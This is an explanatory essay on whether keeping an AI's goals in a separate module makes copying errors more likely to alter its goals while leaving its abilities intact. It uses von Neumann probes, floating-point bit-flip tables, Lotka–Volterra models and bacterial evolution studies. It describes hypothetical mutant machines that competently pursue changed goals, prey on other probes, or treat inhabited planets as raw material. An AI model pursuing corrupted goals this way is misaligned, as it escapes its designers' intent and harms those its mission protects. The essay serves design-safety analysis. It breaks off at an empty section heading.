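# Whether storing an AI's goals in a separate module makes goal-only copying errors more likely

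## How an error could change a machine's goals and leave its abilities intact

A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, is a hypothetical spacecraft that flies to another star, mines the asteroids there and builds copies of itself, which fly on to further stars. Each new probe needs its own copy of the program, and an error could occur each time the program is copied. Many errors would wreck the new probe, but an error could also change the probe's goals and leave its abilities intact. How likely that is may depend on where the designers put the goals. They could keep them in a small separate module, such as a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes), or let them spread through the same numbers that encode the machine's skills. The question applies to any AI system, since all of them consist of stored information that hardware can corrupt, but the probe is the clearest case because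 no engineer is nearby to notice the error.

### One flipped bit

Suppose the probe's program contains a table of priorities, in which surveying the star system has a weight of 100 and making copies has a weight of 10, each stored as an eight-bit number. During copying, a cosmic ray flips one bit in the weight for making copies. If it is the lowest bit, 10 becomes 11 and the new probe's behavior doesn't noticeably change. If it is the highest bit, 10 becomes 138, and the new probe ranks copying itself above the survey it was built for. It still navigates, mines and builds as well as its parent did.

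| Result | Where the flipped bit might lie | What the new probe does |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Unused memory, or the last digit of a number | Works as its parent did |
| Breakdown | The routine that starts the computer | Never leaves the asteroid |
| Lost skill | The code that analyses light from planets | Sets out to survey, and does it badly |
| Changed goals, skill intact | The table of priorities | Carries out a different mission competently |
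| Both changed | A routine that the priorities and the planner share | Pursues something else, clumsily |

A mutation is an unintended change in stored information that later copies inherit. A viable mutant is a changed copy that still works well enough to act and copy itself. A goal-only mutation changes what the system pursues but leaves its competence roughly intact, as when a number in its stored goal changes from 10 to 138. A breakdown affects only the probe in which it occurs, but every descendant inherits a goal-only mutation, along with the skill needed to act on it.

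A lost skill and a changed goal are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. A probe that has stopped sending back surveys may have lost either the ability or the aim, and an observer would have to watch the rest of its behaviour to tell which. A probe with broken analysis code still takes up a survey orbit and points its telescope at the planets, while one with altered priorities goes straight to the asteroids. The probe that eats other probes, the most discussed mutant in the literature, is hard to place in either category.

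### Two ways to store a goal

A goal module is the part of a system that specifies what the system should bring about, stored separately from the rest by its designers. The capability module is everything that models the world, plans and acts, whatever the goal. A separated design has both modules, while an integrated design uses the same parameters for goals and abilities.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a detailed example of a separated design in 2022. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlines its six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a short-term memory keeps track of it. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts what would follow, and a cost module turns the prediction into a single number, the agent's "discomfort". The actor looks for the sequence with the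 lowest predicted cost and carries out its first action, and then the cycle repeats. The sixth module, the configurator, adjusts the others for the current task.

The goal is in the cost module, which has two parts. The intrinsic cost computes immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or the breach of a hard-coded rule, and is "hard-wired and immutable (not trainable)". The critic is trainable and predicts future intrinsic cost. If someone rewrote the intrinsic cost, the world model would predict as accurately as before, and the actor would search just as well, but for actions that serve a different goal. "Immutable" here means that learning doesn't change the intrinsic cost. A cosmic ray still could, and so could a mistake in the blueprint from which a daughter probe builds its hard-wired parts.

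Even this design does not perfectly separate the goal from the rest of the agent. The critic's forecasts are learned from the goal, so they would be wrong for a while after the goal changed. Slides from an April 2022 talk by LeCun (2022) also describe how the agent can use action sequences found by slow planning to train a policy module, which then produces actions without a search. The module's learned habits would reflect the old cost. A copy with a corrupted intrinsic cost might therefore plan for the new goal but react out of habit for the old one, at least until it retrained.

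The architecture is still known mainly as a proposal rather than a working system. In 2022 Meta AI listed how to train the critic and how to build the configurator among the open problems. As of 2026, the work that most clearly descends from the architecture concerns the world model. JEPA Wiki's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes LeCun's position paper as the root of the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) family. These networks learn to predict an abstract summary of one thing, such as the next part of a video, from a summary of another. A JEPA alone is a capability module and has no goal until someone attaches a cost function.

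Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, or those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, are integrated designs. Each is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights, which its makers first train to predict text. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good conduct, and this second stage adjusts the weights that the first stage produced. The resulting tendencies to be helpful or to refuse certain requests have no file of their own. (Operators also give these models written instructions at the time of use, which brings a small explicit goal back in, but the trained tendencies stay in the weights.)

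Many systems fall in between, because their designers write the goal down explicitly but use it only during training. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule rates what the network does, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the scores. Once training ends, the network can act without the rule. A probe that carried such a network would be an integrated design in flight, even with the scoring rule still on board. A flipped bit in the rule would have no effect as long as each probe copied its finished weights to the next.

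The corrupted rule would matter, however, if each new probe trained its network afresh, perhaps to suit local conditions. The rule would then shape the daughter, and training would make her good at pursuing the wrong goal. An error of this kind could therefore have no effect for many generations, until probes began retraining, and then take effect all at once. Inheritance depends on which stored information is used to produce the next machine, so a probe that retrains its offspring from a written rule behaves like a separated design even if no single probe looks like one.

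### From von Neumann's tape to mutant probes

That distinction goes back to the origin of the subject, von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines. He developed it in the 1940s, as Universe Today's *Maybe Self-Replicating Robot Probes are Destroying Each Other* recounts, and Arthur Burks published it in 1966, after von Neumann's death. In the theory, a machine carries a description of itself on a tape. It follows the tape's instructions to build a duplicate, then copies the tape and gives the copy to the duplicate. The duplicate therefore inherits any error on the tape, but it need not inherit damage to the original machine's body.

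The physicist Frank Tipler connected von Neumann's ideas to space travel in 1980, extending an argument by Michael Hart. According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), Tipler asked what would happen if a civilisation sent out probes that each studied a new world and built another probe. Such machines would fill the galaxy in a small fraction of its age. None has turned up here, so Tipler concluded that nobody else exists to send them. The puzzle of why no visitors have appeared is called the Fermi paradox, and most writing about mutant probes is an attempt to solve it.

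Some doubt that such a probe could exist at all. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026) objects that a 1980 NASA study had the machine make 90 to 96 per cent of its own parts but left out the hardest ones, such as semiconductors and precision bearings. This is a serious problem for Tipler's conclusion, but it matters less for the question of goals, which requires only a program that someone or something copies.

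*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) describes Carl Sagan and William Newman's 1983 reply to Tipler. They argued that no prudent civilisation would build self-replicating probes, because a mutation might permit and motivate the probes to destroy their makers or to multiply without limit. Tipler had already conceded the danger in his 1980 paper, but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can build in restrictions so deep that any mutated probe would never function. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough. This is a short number computed from the whole program, which no longer matches if the program has changed.

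Wiley also estimates that the risk of a "cancer" for the whole galactic project is about one hundred-thousandth of one person's. He reasons that filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion replications. A human body goes through some 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never develop a malignancy. The comparison assumes that copying a probe is no more error-prone than dividing a cell, which nobody knows. It also counts only runaway growth, so it would miss a probe that multiplied at the normal rate but pursued a different goal.

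Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, agrees with Tipler about mutation. Ellery argues that with two offspring per probe, 24 generations would produce about 424 billion probes, leaving little time for evolution, and that error-correcting codes could prevent it anyway. Ellery adds that a mutation would most likely end in "abject failure due to brittleness". This is plausible for ordinary program code, where one wrong instruction can crash the machine, but much less plausible for a number in a table of priorities. If an error changed a weight from 10 to 138, the new weight would still be valid and the planner would still run.

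The nearest early statement of the question about goals comes from neither side of the main dispute. Tipler summarised his case in a comment for the magazine Physics Today in 1981, and the magazine printed readers' replies in March 1982 under the title *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. In one of those letters, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj argued that some probes would eventually attack others as a convenient source of refined material. For them, the only real question was how long the coded rule against cannibalism would last. They thought infallible self-repair would take infinite energy. They imagined one rule failing in a machine that otherwise works. *Don't build von neumann machines* (1982), a Science Frontiers digest of the exchange, made the more general point that radiation might alter the machines' programs and memories and so affect their "behavior and objectives".

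### What the later models leave out

Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand proposed in 2005 that mutant probes preying on others would keep the number of probes down, which would explain why we see none. Forgan tested this idea in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) by running the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard model of predators and prey, at each of 500 stars, with probes travelling between them. For a wide range of settings, the two populations coexisted stably and plenty of unmutated probes remained, so predation does not explain their absence from view.

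Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, objected that Forgan's predators could live only on other probes, as foxes live on rabbits, whereas a mutant probe could still mine asteroids. Their version, with x for the original probes and y for the mutants, is:

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

Here α is the growth rate of the originals and β their losses to predation. The mutants gain from predation at rate δ and die at rate γ. B is the small rate at which originals turn into mutants, and A, the new term, is the rate at which mutants multiply on ordinary raw material. If A is larger than γ, the mutants increase even without prey. Their number y keeps rising until βy exceeds α − B, and from then on the originals dwindle towards zero while the mutants fill the galaxy. The same happens with B set to zero, so a single mutation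 is enough.

A third line of work concerns manufacturing more than programs. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) considers imprecise machines that build slightly less precise copies of themselves. In his toy model, the working quality after n generations is qⁿ. If q is 0.95, quality falls below a tenth of the original after 45 generations, and replication stops some 225 light years from home. Kowald calls this an error catastrophe and points out that it happens "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers. He assumes that robotic probes "will never change their minds or question their mission", so in his model errors can make a probe fail but cannot change its goals.

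None of these authors estimates how often an error would change a probe's goals without affecting the rest of it. They also disagree on what a cannibal probe is. Wiley reports that Chyba and Hand's mutants discard their original imperative of exploration, which is a changed goal. In the Nadjs' account, a prohibition has worn away. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the mutant no longer recognises other probes as "self" and consumes them as raw material. It may have the same goals as its parent and simply mistake other probes for asteroids. An engineer deciding where to store the goals would need to distinguish these cases, although population equations can treat them the same because all three mutants behave alike.

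Chen and colleagues come closest to that engineer's problem in their closing discussion, where they advise against programming a probe to stop foraging once its self-recognition becomes faulty. If the two functions are coupled, they argue, a single mutation is more likely to affect both, which could produce a defective predator that feeds only on the original probes and holds back the whole population. If the functions are independent, a mutant that has lost self-recognition is more likely to keep foraging competently and spread. They count that as a success because they assume the aim is to have as many probes as possible. For a designer who cares what the probes are for, the same reasoning counts against independence, because it lets one function change while the other keeps working. Their argument is qualitative, though, and they say only that coupling "conceivably" has this effect.

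Applying the same reasoning about self-recognition to goals gives the intuition that needs testing. In a separated design, the bit flip that turns 10 into 138 changes nothing that the navigator or the planner uses, so the mutant can still travel. In an integrated design, a weight that contributes to the system's values presumably also contributes to its arithmetic and its grasp of language. Damage heavy enough to shift the values should therefore impair those abilities too, and a probe that can no longer build a working copy can't pass on its altered values.

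The intuition that a separate goal module makes goal-only errors more likely could be wrong for two reasons. The module may be so small that random errors almost never hit it, even though any that did would change only the goals. And in an integrated system, values may be easier to damage than skills, so that minor errors degrade the values first and leave the machine's abilities intact.

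## Estimating the chance of a goal-only error in each design

Both objections concern how many bits an error could strike and how many of those strikes would alter only the goals. A simple model can show how large these numbers must be before the intuition fails. The model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its inputs for a probe or for any AI system, and one of them is uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

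### Counting the bits

Let p be the chance that a given bit comes out wrong when a probe copies its program, and assume for now that errors strike each bit independently. A goal module of g bits then picks up p·g errors per copy on average. Some of these do nothing, and others leave a goal that the planner cannot use. Let f be the share that produces a different goal that still works, which depends on how the designers wrote the goal. The average number of goal-only mutations per copy is

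separated design: p·g·f

An integrated design has no such module, so an error anywhere in its N bits could matter. Let h be the share of all single-bit errors that change the goals and leave the abilities roughly intact. The average is now

integrated design: p·N·h

The separated design is therefore the more exposed of the two only if

h < g·f / N

The error rate p cancels out, so the comparison depends on two counts. g·f is the number of bits in the goal module whose corruption would give the probe a new working goal, and N·h is the number of bits with that effect in the integrated network. Better copying reduces the number of mutants in both designs but does not change which design has more of them, unless the engineers copy the small goal module more carefully than everything else.

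Suppose the goal module has 10⁴ bits (1,250 bytes, or about 200 words of text) and a tenth of its errors yield a working goal. Suppose the integrated network has 10¹² bits, enough for some 60 billion weights of 16 bits each. If p is 10⁻¹⁵, about one in a thousand copies of that network contains at least one error. The number of copies is Wiley's figure of 100 billion replications to fill the galaxy. The table gives two guesses for h that differ by a factor of a million.

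| | Separated | Integrated, h = 10⁻⁶ | Integrated, h = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits that change the goals alone | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Goal-only mutations per copy | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Expected mutations in 10¹¹ copies | 0.1 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Chance of at least one | 9.5% | nearly 100% | 0.01% |

The last row follows from the one above it. *Fluctuation Analysis* explains that the number of mutations in a growing cell culture follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the mutation rate times the final number of cells. If the mean is 0.1, the chance of at least one mutation is 1 − e⁻⁰·¹, about 9.5 per cent.

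With these inputs, the two designs are equally likely to have a goal-only error when h = 10⁻⁹, or a thousand sensitive bits in the whole network. With more sensitive bits than that, the integrated design is more likely to have one. Engineers could count g by looking at their own code, and could estimate f by flipping the module's bits one at a time. Estimating h is much harder. To detect a share as small as one in a billion by random sampling, they would have to try billions of single-bit errors and test both the goals and the skills of each damaged copy.

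The size of the goal module is also an assumption, and 10⁴ bits favors the modular design because it is realistic only if someone can state the goal briefly. Designers who cannot write down what they want might train a separate network to score outcomes, and that network could have 10¹¹ bits. The share f would probably be far below 0.1, since most single weights matter little, but even if f were 10⁻⁶, the module would contain 100,000 sensitive bits.

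### How often, and how competent

The intuition in favour of integration runs together two probabilities. One is the chance that a copy has changed goals and intact skills. The other is the chance that its skills are intact, given that its goals have changed. They are related by a simple product:

goal-only rate = rate of goal changes × chance that skill is intact, given a goal change

In the separated design, the second factor is close to 1. If an error gives a probe a new working goal, its navigation and planning suffer only if the same copy contains another error elsewhere. With about 10¹² other bits, the chance of that is one in a thousand, so the mutant is at least 99.9 per cent likely to be as capable as its parent. But such a mutant appears only once in 10¹² copies.

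In a hypothetical integrated design, one error in 10,000 changes the goals, and only 1 per cent of those errors leave the probe's skills intact, as the intuition would predict. But the goals change in one copy out of ten million, because many more bits can affect them, so the chance of a competent mutant is 10⁻⁹ per copy. That is a thousand times the chance in the separated design, even though almost all of the integrated design's mutants are incompetent.

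Chen and colleagues' argument that coupled functions tend to fail together concerns only the second factor. Sharing parts can raise the first factor by increasing the number of places where an error could affect the goals, and the population equations leave out this effect. Someone choosing between the designs needs the product of the two factors. The second factor alone is useful later, for instance to someone who has found a probe with strange goals and wants to estimate how capable it is.

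### From one mutation to many mutants

The expected number of mutant probes is higher than the expected 0.1 mutations, because each mutant copies itself. If the fleet doubles every generation, an error is less likely in an earlier generation, because fewer copies exist, but it passes to proportionally more of the final fleet. These effects cancel, so each generation adds about the same amount to the average number of mutants. Reaching 10¹¹ probes takes between 36 and 37 doublings, which gives roughly 4 mutants on average in the separated design.

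That average is misleading because very rare, very large events account for most of it, as *Excess of mutational jackpot events in expanding populations* (Fusco, Gralka and colleagues, 2016) points out for bacteria. About nine galaxies in ten would have no mutants. In a tiny fraction, an error among the first thousand copies would produce at least a hundred million mutants. Geneticists call such an early, prolific mutation a jackpot.

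Probes would spread outwards from one star, more like a bacterial colony on a plate, where only the cells at the edge have room to grow, than like bacteria in a shaken flask. Fusco and colleagues grew *E. coli* both ways to similar numbers and sequenced the results. The colonies contained about ten times as many mutant clones that each made up more than 1 per cent of the population as the flask cultures did. A mutation that arises at the edge can be carried outwards as the colony grows, so even a late error can spread over a large territory.

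Covering long distances also adds generations of copying. Kowald assumes stars are five light years apart, so a line of probes would make about 10,000 successive copies to cover 50,000 light years, roughly the radius of the galaxy's disc. A typical probe would then be thousands of copies removed from the original instead of 36 or 37. In the separated design, the expected number of mutants would rise from about 4 to several hundred, while the chance of any goal-only mutation occurring would still be about 10 per cent. These multipliers apply equally to the integrated design, so they change the size of the possible disaster without changing how the two designs compare.

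### Many small errors

The analysis so far has considered only a single flipped bit. In a neural network, most weights contribute a little to many behaviours, so a single error will usually change nothing detectable. If every error were small, h would be practically zero for the first error, and an integrated design would produce mutants only as errors accumulated over successive generations of copies.

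Suppose each error pushes the goals and the skills a small distance in a random direction. The pushes partly cancel, so the total displacement grows with the square root of the number of errors, and four times as many errors move the system twice as far. Suppose also that goals change noticeably after about 10,000 errors, and that skills fail at twice that displacement, which takes about 40,000 errors. Any copy with between 10,000 and 40,000 errors is then a goal-only mutant. If the skills failed first, there would be no such range, because a copy would already be incompetent by the time its goals had shifted.

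A trait's tolerance is how much random disturbance it survives before it changes noticeably. Small errors in an integrated system produce goal-only mutants only if its goals have a lower tolerance than its abilities, except in a few copies where the errors happen to fall in an unusual pattern. Two traits can differ in tolerance even if they depend on all the same weights, so pleiotropy, the effect of one parameter on several traits at once, does not determine whether goal-only errors are likely. Experiments on damaged language models are needed to find out whether values or skills change first in a real network.

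The time this takes depends heavily on p. At p = 10⁻¹⁵, the network gains one error per thousand copies, so a line needs ten million generations to accumulate 10,000 errors. Kowald allows 500 years to build a probe and 500 to reach the next star, so this would take ten billion years, close to the age of the galaxy. At p = 10⁻¹², the same damage takes ten million years. Small errors could therefore be the main danger at the higher error rate, though they are negligible at the lower one.

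Some errors in a network are large, however. A common format stores each weight in 16 bits, five of which are an exponent that sets the number's scale. Flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.01 changes it by less than a tenth of a per cent, but flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into about 655. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected random faults into three language models during thirteen kinds of task and found that specific exponent bits dominated the damage in this format. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials that randomly corrupted a small language model. Most left its text prediction near normal, but 26 ruined it, and the paper traces some failures to a single bit. Both studies measured skill, not goals, but they show that some bits matter far more than others. If h is not zero, a small set of bits may therefore account for most of it.

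### Selection for competence

After many generations, the errors that remain in the fleet are a biased sample of the errors that occurred. Errors that wreck a probe disappear with it, but a probe that competently pursues a different goal may leave as many descendants as its parent would have.

Geneticists know this pattern from the neutral theory of molecular evolution, which Motoo Kimura proposed in the late 1960s. *Molecular Population Genetics* (Casillas and Barbadilla, 2017) summarises the theory: selection quickly removes strongly harmful mutations, and most of the variation that remains within a species has no effect on survival. Neutral mutations become fixed, meaning that the whole population carries them, at the same rate as they arise in each individual. *The Molecular Clock of Neutral Evolution Can Be Accelerated or Slowed* gives the derivation. If u is the rate of neutral mutation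 per individual per generation, a constant population of M individuals produces M·u new neutral mutations each generation, and each has a 1/M chance of eventually becoming fixed. The rate of fixation is therefore M·u × 1/M = u, whatever the population size.

Kimura's rule has the same form as the expression for the separated design. In the notation of *Near Neutral Selectionist Theories (NNST) for SARS-CoV-2*, it is c = μ·f₀, where μ is the mutation rate and f₀ is the share of mutations that are strictly neutral. For a goal module, μ is p·g and f₀ is f, provided that the new goals do not affect copying. Along a single line of 10,000 probes, the expected number of inherited goal-only errors is 10,000 × 10⁻¹², or one in a hundred million. Selection keeps the skills working, but it neither creates nor removes these goal errors.

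#### Goals that affect copying

The proviso about copying matters a great deal because an error that removes the goal of replication ends the line, just as a broken engine does. An error that strengthens the goal can make the line grow faster. If a mutant makes three copies in the time its relatives make two, then after 20 generations it has about 3,300 times as many descendants as an unmutated probe. Changing the weight of replication from 10 to 138 in a table of priorities could easily have this effect.

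Surveying planets takes time and material that a probe could use for copying, so a mutant that stops surveying gains an advantage. According to *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits*, traits that organisms no longer need decay slowly if they don't reduce fitness, and faster if they do, because selection then favours their loss. The genes for eyes and pigment in a Mexican cavefish show signs of such selection. Treating goal errors as neutral therefore underestimates how fast probes would lose the original mission, unless the designers made replication depend on completing the survey.

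#### Goals that share parameters with skill

In an integrated design, selection for skill can also protect the goals, because removing a copy that has lost competence also removes any altered goals it carries. *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes* (Wang and DuBose, 2025) models this effect in organisms that have one trait they always use and another they use only under certain conditions. The trait they always use can represent an AI's skills, and the other can represent its goals.

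In their model, r is the share of a parameter's effect that goes to the unused trait, and 1 − r the share that goes to the used one. V is how widely the parameter varies across the population. As long as the second trait stays unused, V changes from one generation to the next according to

Vₜ₊₁ = Vₜ / (1 + 2SVₜ) + σₘ², with S = σₛ(1 − r)²

The term σₘ² is the variation that new mutations add, and σₛ is the strength of selection. If r is 1, the two traits share nothing, S is zero, and the variation V grows without limit. With Wang and DuBose's settings of σₘ = 0.1 and σₛ = 1, it reaches 0.5 after fifty generations. If r is 0.5, V levels off at about 0.15, where selection removes variation as fast as mutation adds it. In their simulations, too, the unused trait decayed fastest when it shared nothing with the used one, and more slowly the more the two had in common.

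This supports the case for integration, with two qualifications. When Wang and DuBose let r mutate, the traits readily became decoupled and the unused one decayed faster, so the protection that sharing gives goals against random errors can weaken over time. Their formula for V also assumes that the skill is already at its best value and selection only keeps it there. If selection instead favours a change in skill, such as faster copying, shared parameters change the goals too.

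Designers could artificially give a separate goal module some of the same protection. The shutdown rule that Chen and colleagues advised against is a "kill" code that disables a new probe once it has mutated beyond an accepted range, much as a cell with irreparable DNA may destroy itself. A similar code tied to the goal module would make an otherwise neutral error fatal. Chen and colleagues also note that mutation might leave the code only partly effective, so that it raised the probe's death rate without stopping it at once.

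Any such protection depends on competition between probes, which is weak at the frontier. *Dissection of the mutation accumulation process during bacterial range expansions* reports that even mildly harmful mutations can spread at the edge of a growing population, and that experiments with *E. coli* confirm this. Similarly, a less capable probe that reaches an empty star first has no competitors there. But Fusco and colleagues found in simulations that mutants with more harmful mutations soon fell behind and were enclosed by their faster relatives. An error that shifts the goals and slightly impairs the skills could still spread far.

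#### A test in bacteria

The longest-running evidence on how quickly a function decays when nothing depends on it comes from twelve populations of *E. coli* that have lived on glucose in Richard Lenski's laboratory experiment since 1988. Their ability to grow on other foods should no longer matter to their survival, so it is roughly comparable to a probe's survey mission. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, measured growth on a range of foods after 20,000 and 50,000 generations. At 20,000 generations, evolved strains grew faster than their ancestors in 165 cases and slower in 99. By 50,000 generations, they grew faster in 119 cases and slower in 167.

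The losses occurred mainly in populations with defective DNA repair, which can raise the mutation rate about a hundredfold. Five of these seven strains had declined on nearly every food, while strains with normal repair still showed more gains than losses. That fits the model, in which unprotected functions decay in proportion to the error rate. The results also show that this decay can be slow, and that an unused function can even improve when it shares machinery with a used one. *The Origins of Specialization*, a commentary on the work, notes that some reactions for digesting other foods may be preserved because they use the same intermediates as reactions the cell needs to build itself.

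*The problem of mediocre generalists* recounts that Cooper and Lenski had earlier attributed the losses to trade-offs, in which adapting to one food damages growth on others. But they had measured respiration rather than growth, and Leiby and Marx showed that this assay showed a decline even on glucose, where the bacteria had clearly improved.

One of Leiby and Marx's results counts against the model. They estimated the target size for each food as the amount of DNA coding for reactions needed for that food but not for glucose. Losses should have been greater for foods with larger targets, but they found no significant relationship. They made the estimates with a computer model of metabolism, and the important mutations may have been in regulatory genes that it left out. The length of a goal module could be an equally poor guide to its exposure to copying errors if errors elsewhere change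 what the module does.

### Where the assumptions fail

The model treats errors as independent, but real faults often come in clusters. For example, one particle can upset several neighbouring memory cells. If errors came in runs of ten bits while p stayed the same, only about a tenth as many copies would have a damaged goal module, but the damage to each would be heavier. In an integrated network, a run of ten flipped bits would usually include part of a weight's exponent, so a greater share of errors would be large.

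Errors concentrated in a few bad copies matter more than errors concentrated in patches within a copy. An average error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ could mean that every copy has that rate, or that one copy in ten billion has an error in every 100,000 bits and the rest are perfect. The bad copy would have a 10 per cent chance of damage to its goal module, but it would also have about ten million errors in the rest of its program and would almost certainly never fly. The separated design would then produce practically no competent mutants, despite having the same average p. The figure of 99.9 per cent for intact skills holds only when errors are sparse.

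The value of p may not stay constant either. The increasingly imprecise machines in Kowald's model would presumably also make more mistakes when they copied the program. He notes that in models of protein synthesis in cells, errors grow until the system collapses if accuracy is below a critical level, while above that level the error rate stabilizes. A fleet below the critical level would have its highest p in the latest generations, when most of the copying takes place. The shares f and h can also change. *Molecular clock in neutral protein evolution* describes how proteins with the same structure differ in the fraction of single mutations they can survive, so a gene's exposure changes as it accumulates harmless mutations. A network that has already absorbed many errors may be more or less fragile than the original.

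The boundary between the modules is the most doubtful assumption of all. A goal module that tells the probe to survey planets relies on the capability module to recognise a planet. An error there could make the probe spend its life surveying comets with great skill, although every bit of the goal module is correct. Let s be the share of errors in the capability module that redirect the probe and leave it competent. If that module also has about N bits, the separated design's rate becomes

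p·(g·f + N·s)

and it is the more exposed design whenever h is less than g·f/N + s. With the earlier numbers, the leak adds as much as the goal module itself once s reaches one in a billion. If s were as large as h, separation would have removed nothing from the network, and the goal module would simply be an additional target.

Saying that the comet-surveying probe has made a mistake and still has its old goal keeps s small by definition, but it doesn't change where the probe goes. The critic in LeCun's architecture, a trained network that predicts future cost, is a harder case. The hard-wired intrinsic cost could be very compact, but the actor relies on the critic for consequences beyond its planning horizon. An error in the critic could therefore make the agent plan skilfully towards outcomes that its intrinsic cost would score as bad. If the critic had 10⁹ bits and errors in only one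 of every 10,000 bits had this effect, it would contain 100,000 sensitive bits, a hundred times as many as the goal module in the worked example.

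## What errors in an explicit goal would make a machine pursue

The worked example assumed that a tenth of the errors in a goal module would produce a different goal that still works. An engineer can check that share, f, by hand if the goal is simple enough to write down. The probe's table of priorities, for example, gives a weight of 100 to surveying a star system and 10 to each copy. This time each weight is a 32-bit floating-point number, a common format in scientific software.

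### One weight, bit by bit

The probe scores a plan by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results:

U = 100 × surveys + 10 × copies

Suppose a star system has enough metal for four copies, and one survey uses as much metal as two copies. The best plan is one survey and two copies, which scores 120. Four copies and no survey would score 40.

Such a number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (a power of two) and 23 for the fraction, which holds the digits (*Single-precision floating-point format*). *Relative error due to a single bit-flip in floating-point arithmetic* (Lowery, 2013) works out the effect of a flip in each field for the 64-bit version, and the same reasoning applies to 32 bits. A flipped sign bit turns x into −x. A flipped fraction bit changes the number by at most half its value, and that limit halves with each place to the right. A flipped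 exponent bit at least doubles the number if it goes from 0 to 1 and at least halves it if it goes from 1 to 0.

For the weight of 10 on copies, the 32 possible errors are:

| Bit that flips | New weight | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −10 | Survey, no copies |
| Highest exponent bit | 3 × 10⁻³⁸ | Survey; copies no longer affect the score |
| Next five exponent bits | 160 to 1.8 × 10²⁰ | No survey, four copies |
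| Last two exponent bits | 2.5 or 20 | Unchanged |
| Any of 23 fraction bits | Between 8 and 14 | Unchanged |

Of these errors, 25 do not change the plan, five make the probe do nothing but copy itself, and two remove its reason to copy. The size of an error is a poor guide to its effect, since weights of 160 and 1.8 × 10²⁰ lead to the same plan. In the second row, the weight is still positive, but it is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds its sum with 100 to 100. Plans with and without copies then tie, and the outcome depends on how the planner breaks ties.

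Of the 32 errors in the survey weight, 27 are harmless, three lead to four copies and no survey, and two make the survey score so large that the copies' contribution to the total is lost in rounding. Over both weights, 8 of the 64 errors, or 12.5 per cent, produce a new goal that the probe would certainly pass on, which is close to the assumed tenth.

The agreement is partly luck. Dividing both weights by ten doesn't change how the plans rank, but it changes the bits that store them. With weights of 10 and 1, only two of the 64 errors lead to the four-copy plan. Seven of the eight exponent bits in the number 1 are 1s, so flipping any of them can only shrink the weight. *Quantifying the Impact of Single Bit Flips on Floating Point Arithmetic* similarly reports that the expected error in a dot product, which is a sum of products like this one, depends strongly on the bit pattern of the exponent,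 and so on scaling. A designer could apparently cut f to a quarter of its value just by choosing different units.

Whether an error changes the mission also depends on the margin between plans. Copying outranks surveying once its weight passes 50. If the designers had set that weight at 45, a flip in the first fraction bit would raise it to 61 and switch the mission from surveying to copying.

### Constant, infinite and unreadable goals

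If an error set every weight to zero, every plan would score the same, and the planner would return whichever one its tie-breaking rule selected, often the first it examined. The probe would probably drift, although it might keep copying itself without a goal if the standard building routine happened to be the first plan examined.

An error that sets one weight to zero and leaves the others intact is more dangerous. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) calls an agent indifferent to a region of the world if its utility doesn't depend on what happens there. The paper's toy example is a "Bit Universe" divided into regions, each a string of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1, and it scores points for 1s, weighted by region. If one region has a weight of zero and enough 0s remain elsewhere, every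 optimal strategy burns all, or all but one, of that region's bits. Similarly, if an error set to zero the weight that protects inhabited planets in a probe's goal, the probe would treat those planets only as a source of metal.

The floating-point format also reserves some bit patterns for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the result of undefined operations such as zero times infinity. Lowery put the chance that a bit flip turns a random 64-bit number into NaN at less than one in 10,000, and the same calculation for 32-bit numbers gives about one in 1,000. But designers don't choose weights at random, and flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of exactly 1 into infinity and any weight between 1 and 2 into NaN.

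With an infinite weight on copies, the original plan and the four-copy plan both score infinity, so the planner cannot rank them. Any test of whether a NaN score is larger than another number returns false, so a planner that keeps the best plan found so far would never replace its first one. These errors are easy to catch, since a start-up check can reject any weight that isn't a finite number.

### Goals in words and in code

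Designers might instead write the goal as text for a language model to read. Ordinary text is redundant, so if a flipped bit turned "survey" into "qurvey", a competent reader would still understand it. Digits lack this redundancy. In ASCII, the standard code for plain text, three of the eight possible flips in the character "2" yield another digit, so "make 2 copies" could become "make 0 copies", "make 3 copies" or "make 6 copies". A flip can also occasionally produce a different real word, changing "mine the asteroids" to "mind the asteroids". Compressing the text would remove the redundancy, and a wrong bit could then garble everything after it, which is more likely to disable the probe than to redirect it.

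Program code is more brittle still, as Ellery's remark about "abject failure" suggests, but in a few places a one-bit error could be dangerous. The symbols < and > differ by one bit in ASCII, and on the common x86 processors a conditional jump and its opposite also differ by one bit. Flipping either bit could turn "keep the plan with the higher score" into "keep the plan with the lower score". If the program used that comparison only for its final choice, the probe would competently pursue the reverse of its goal. The comparison might well be part of the planner, where a checksum on the goal file would not cover it.

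### Errors of reference

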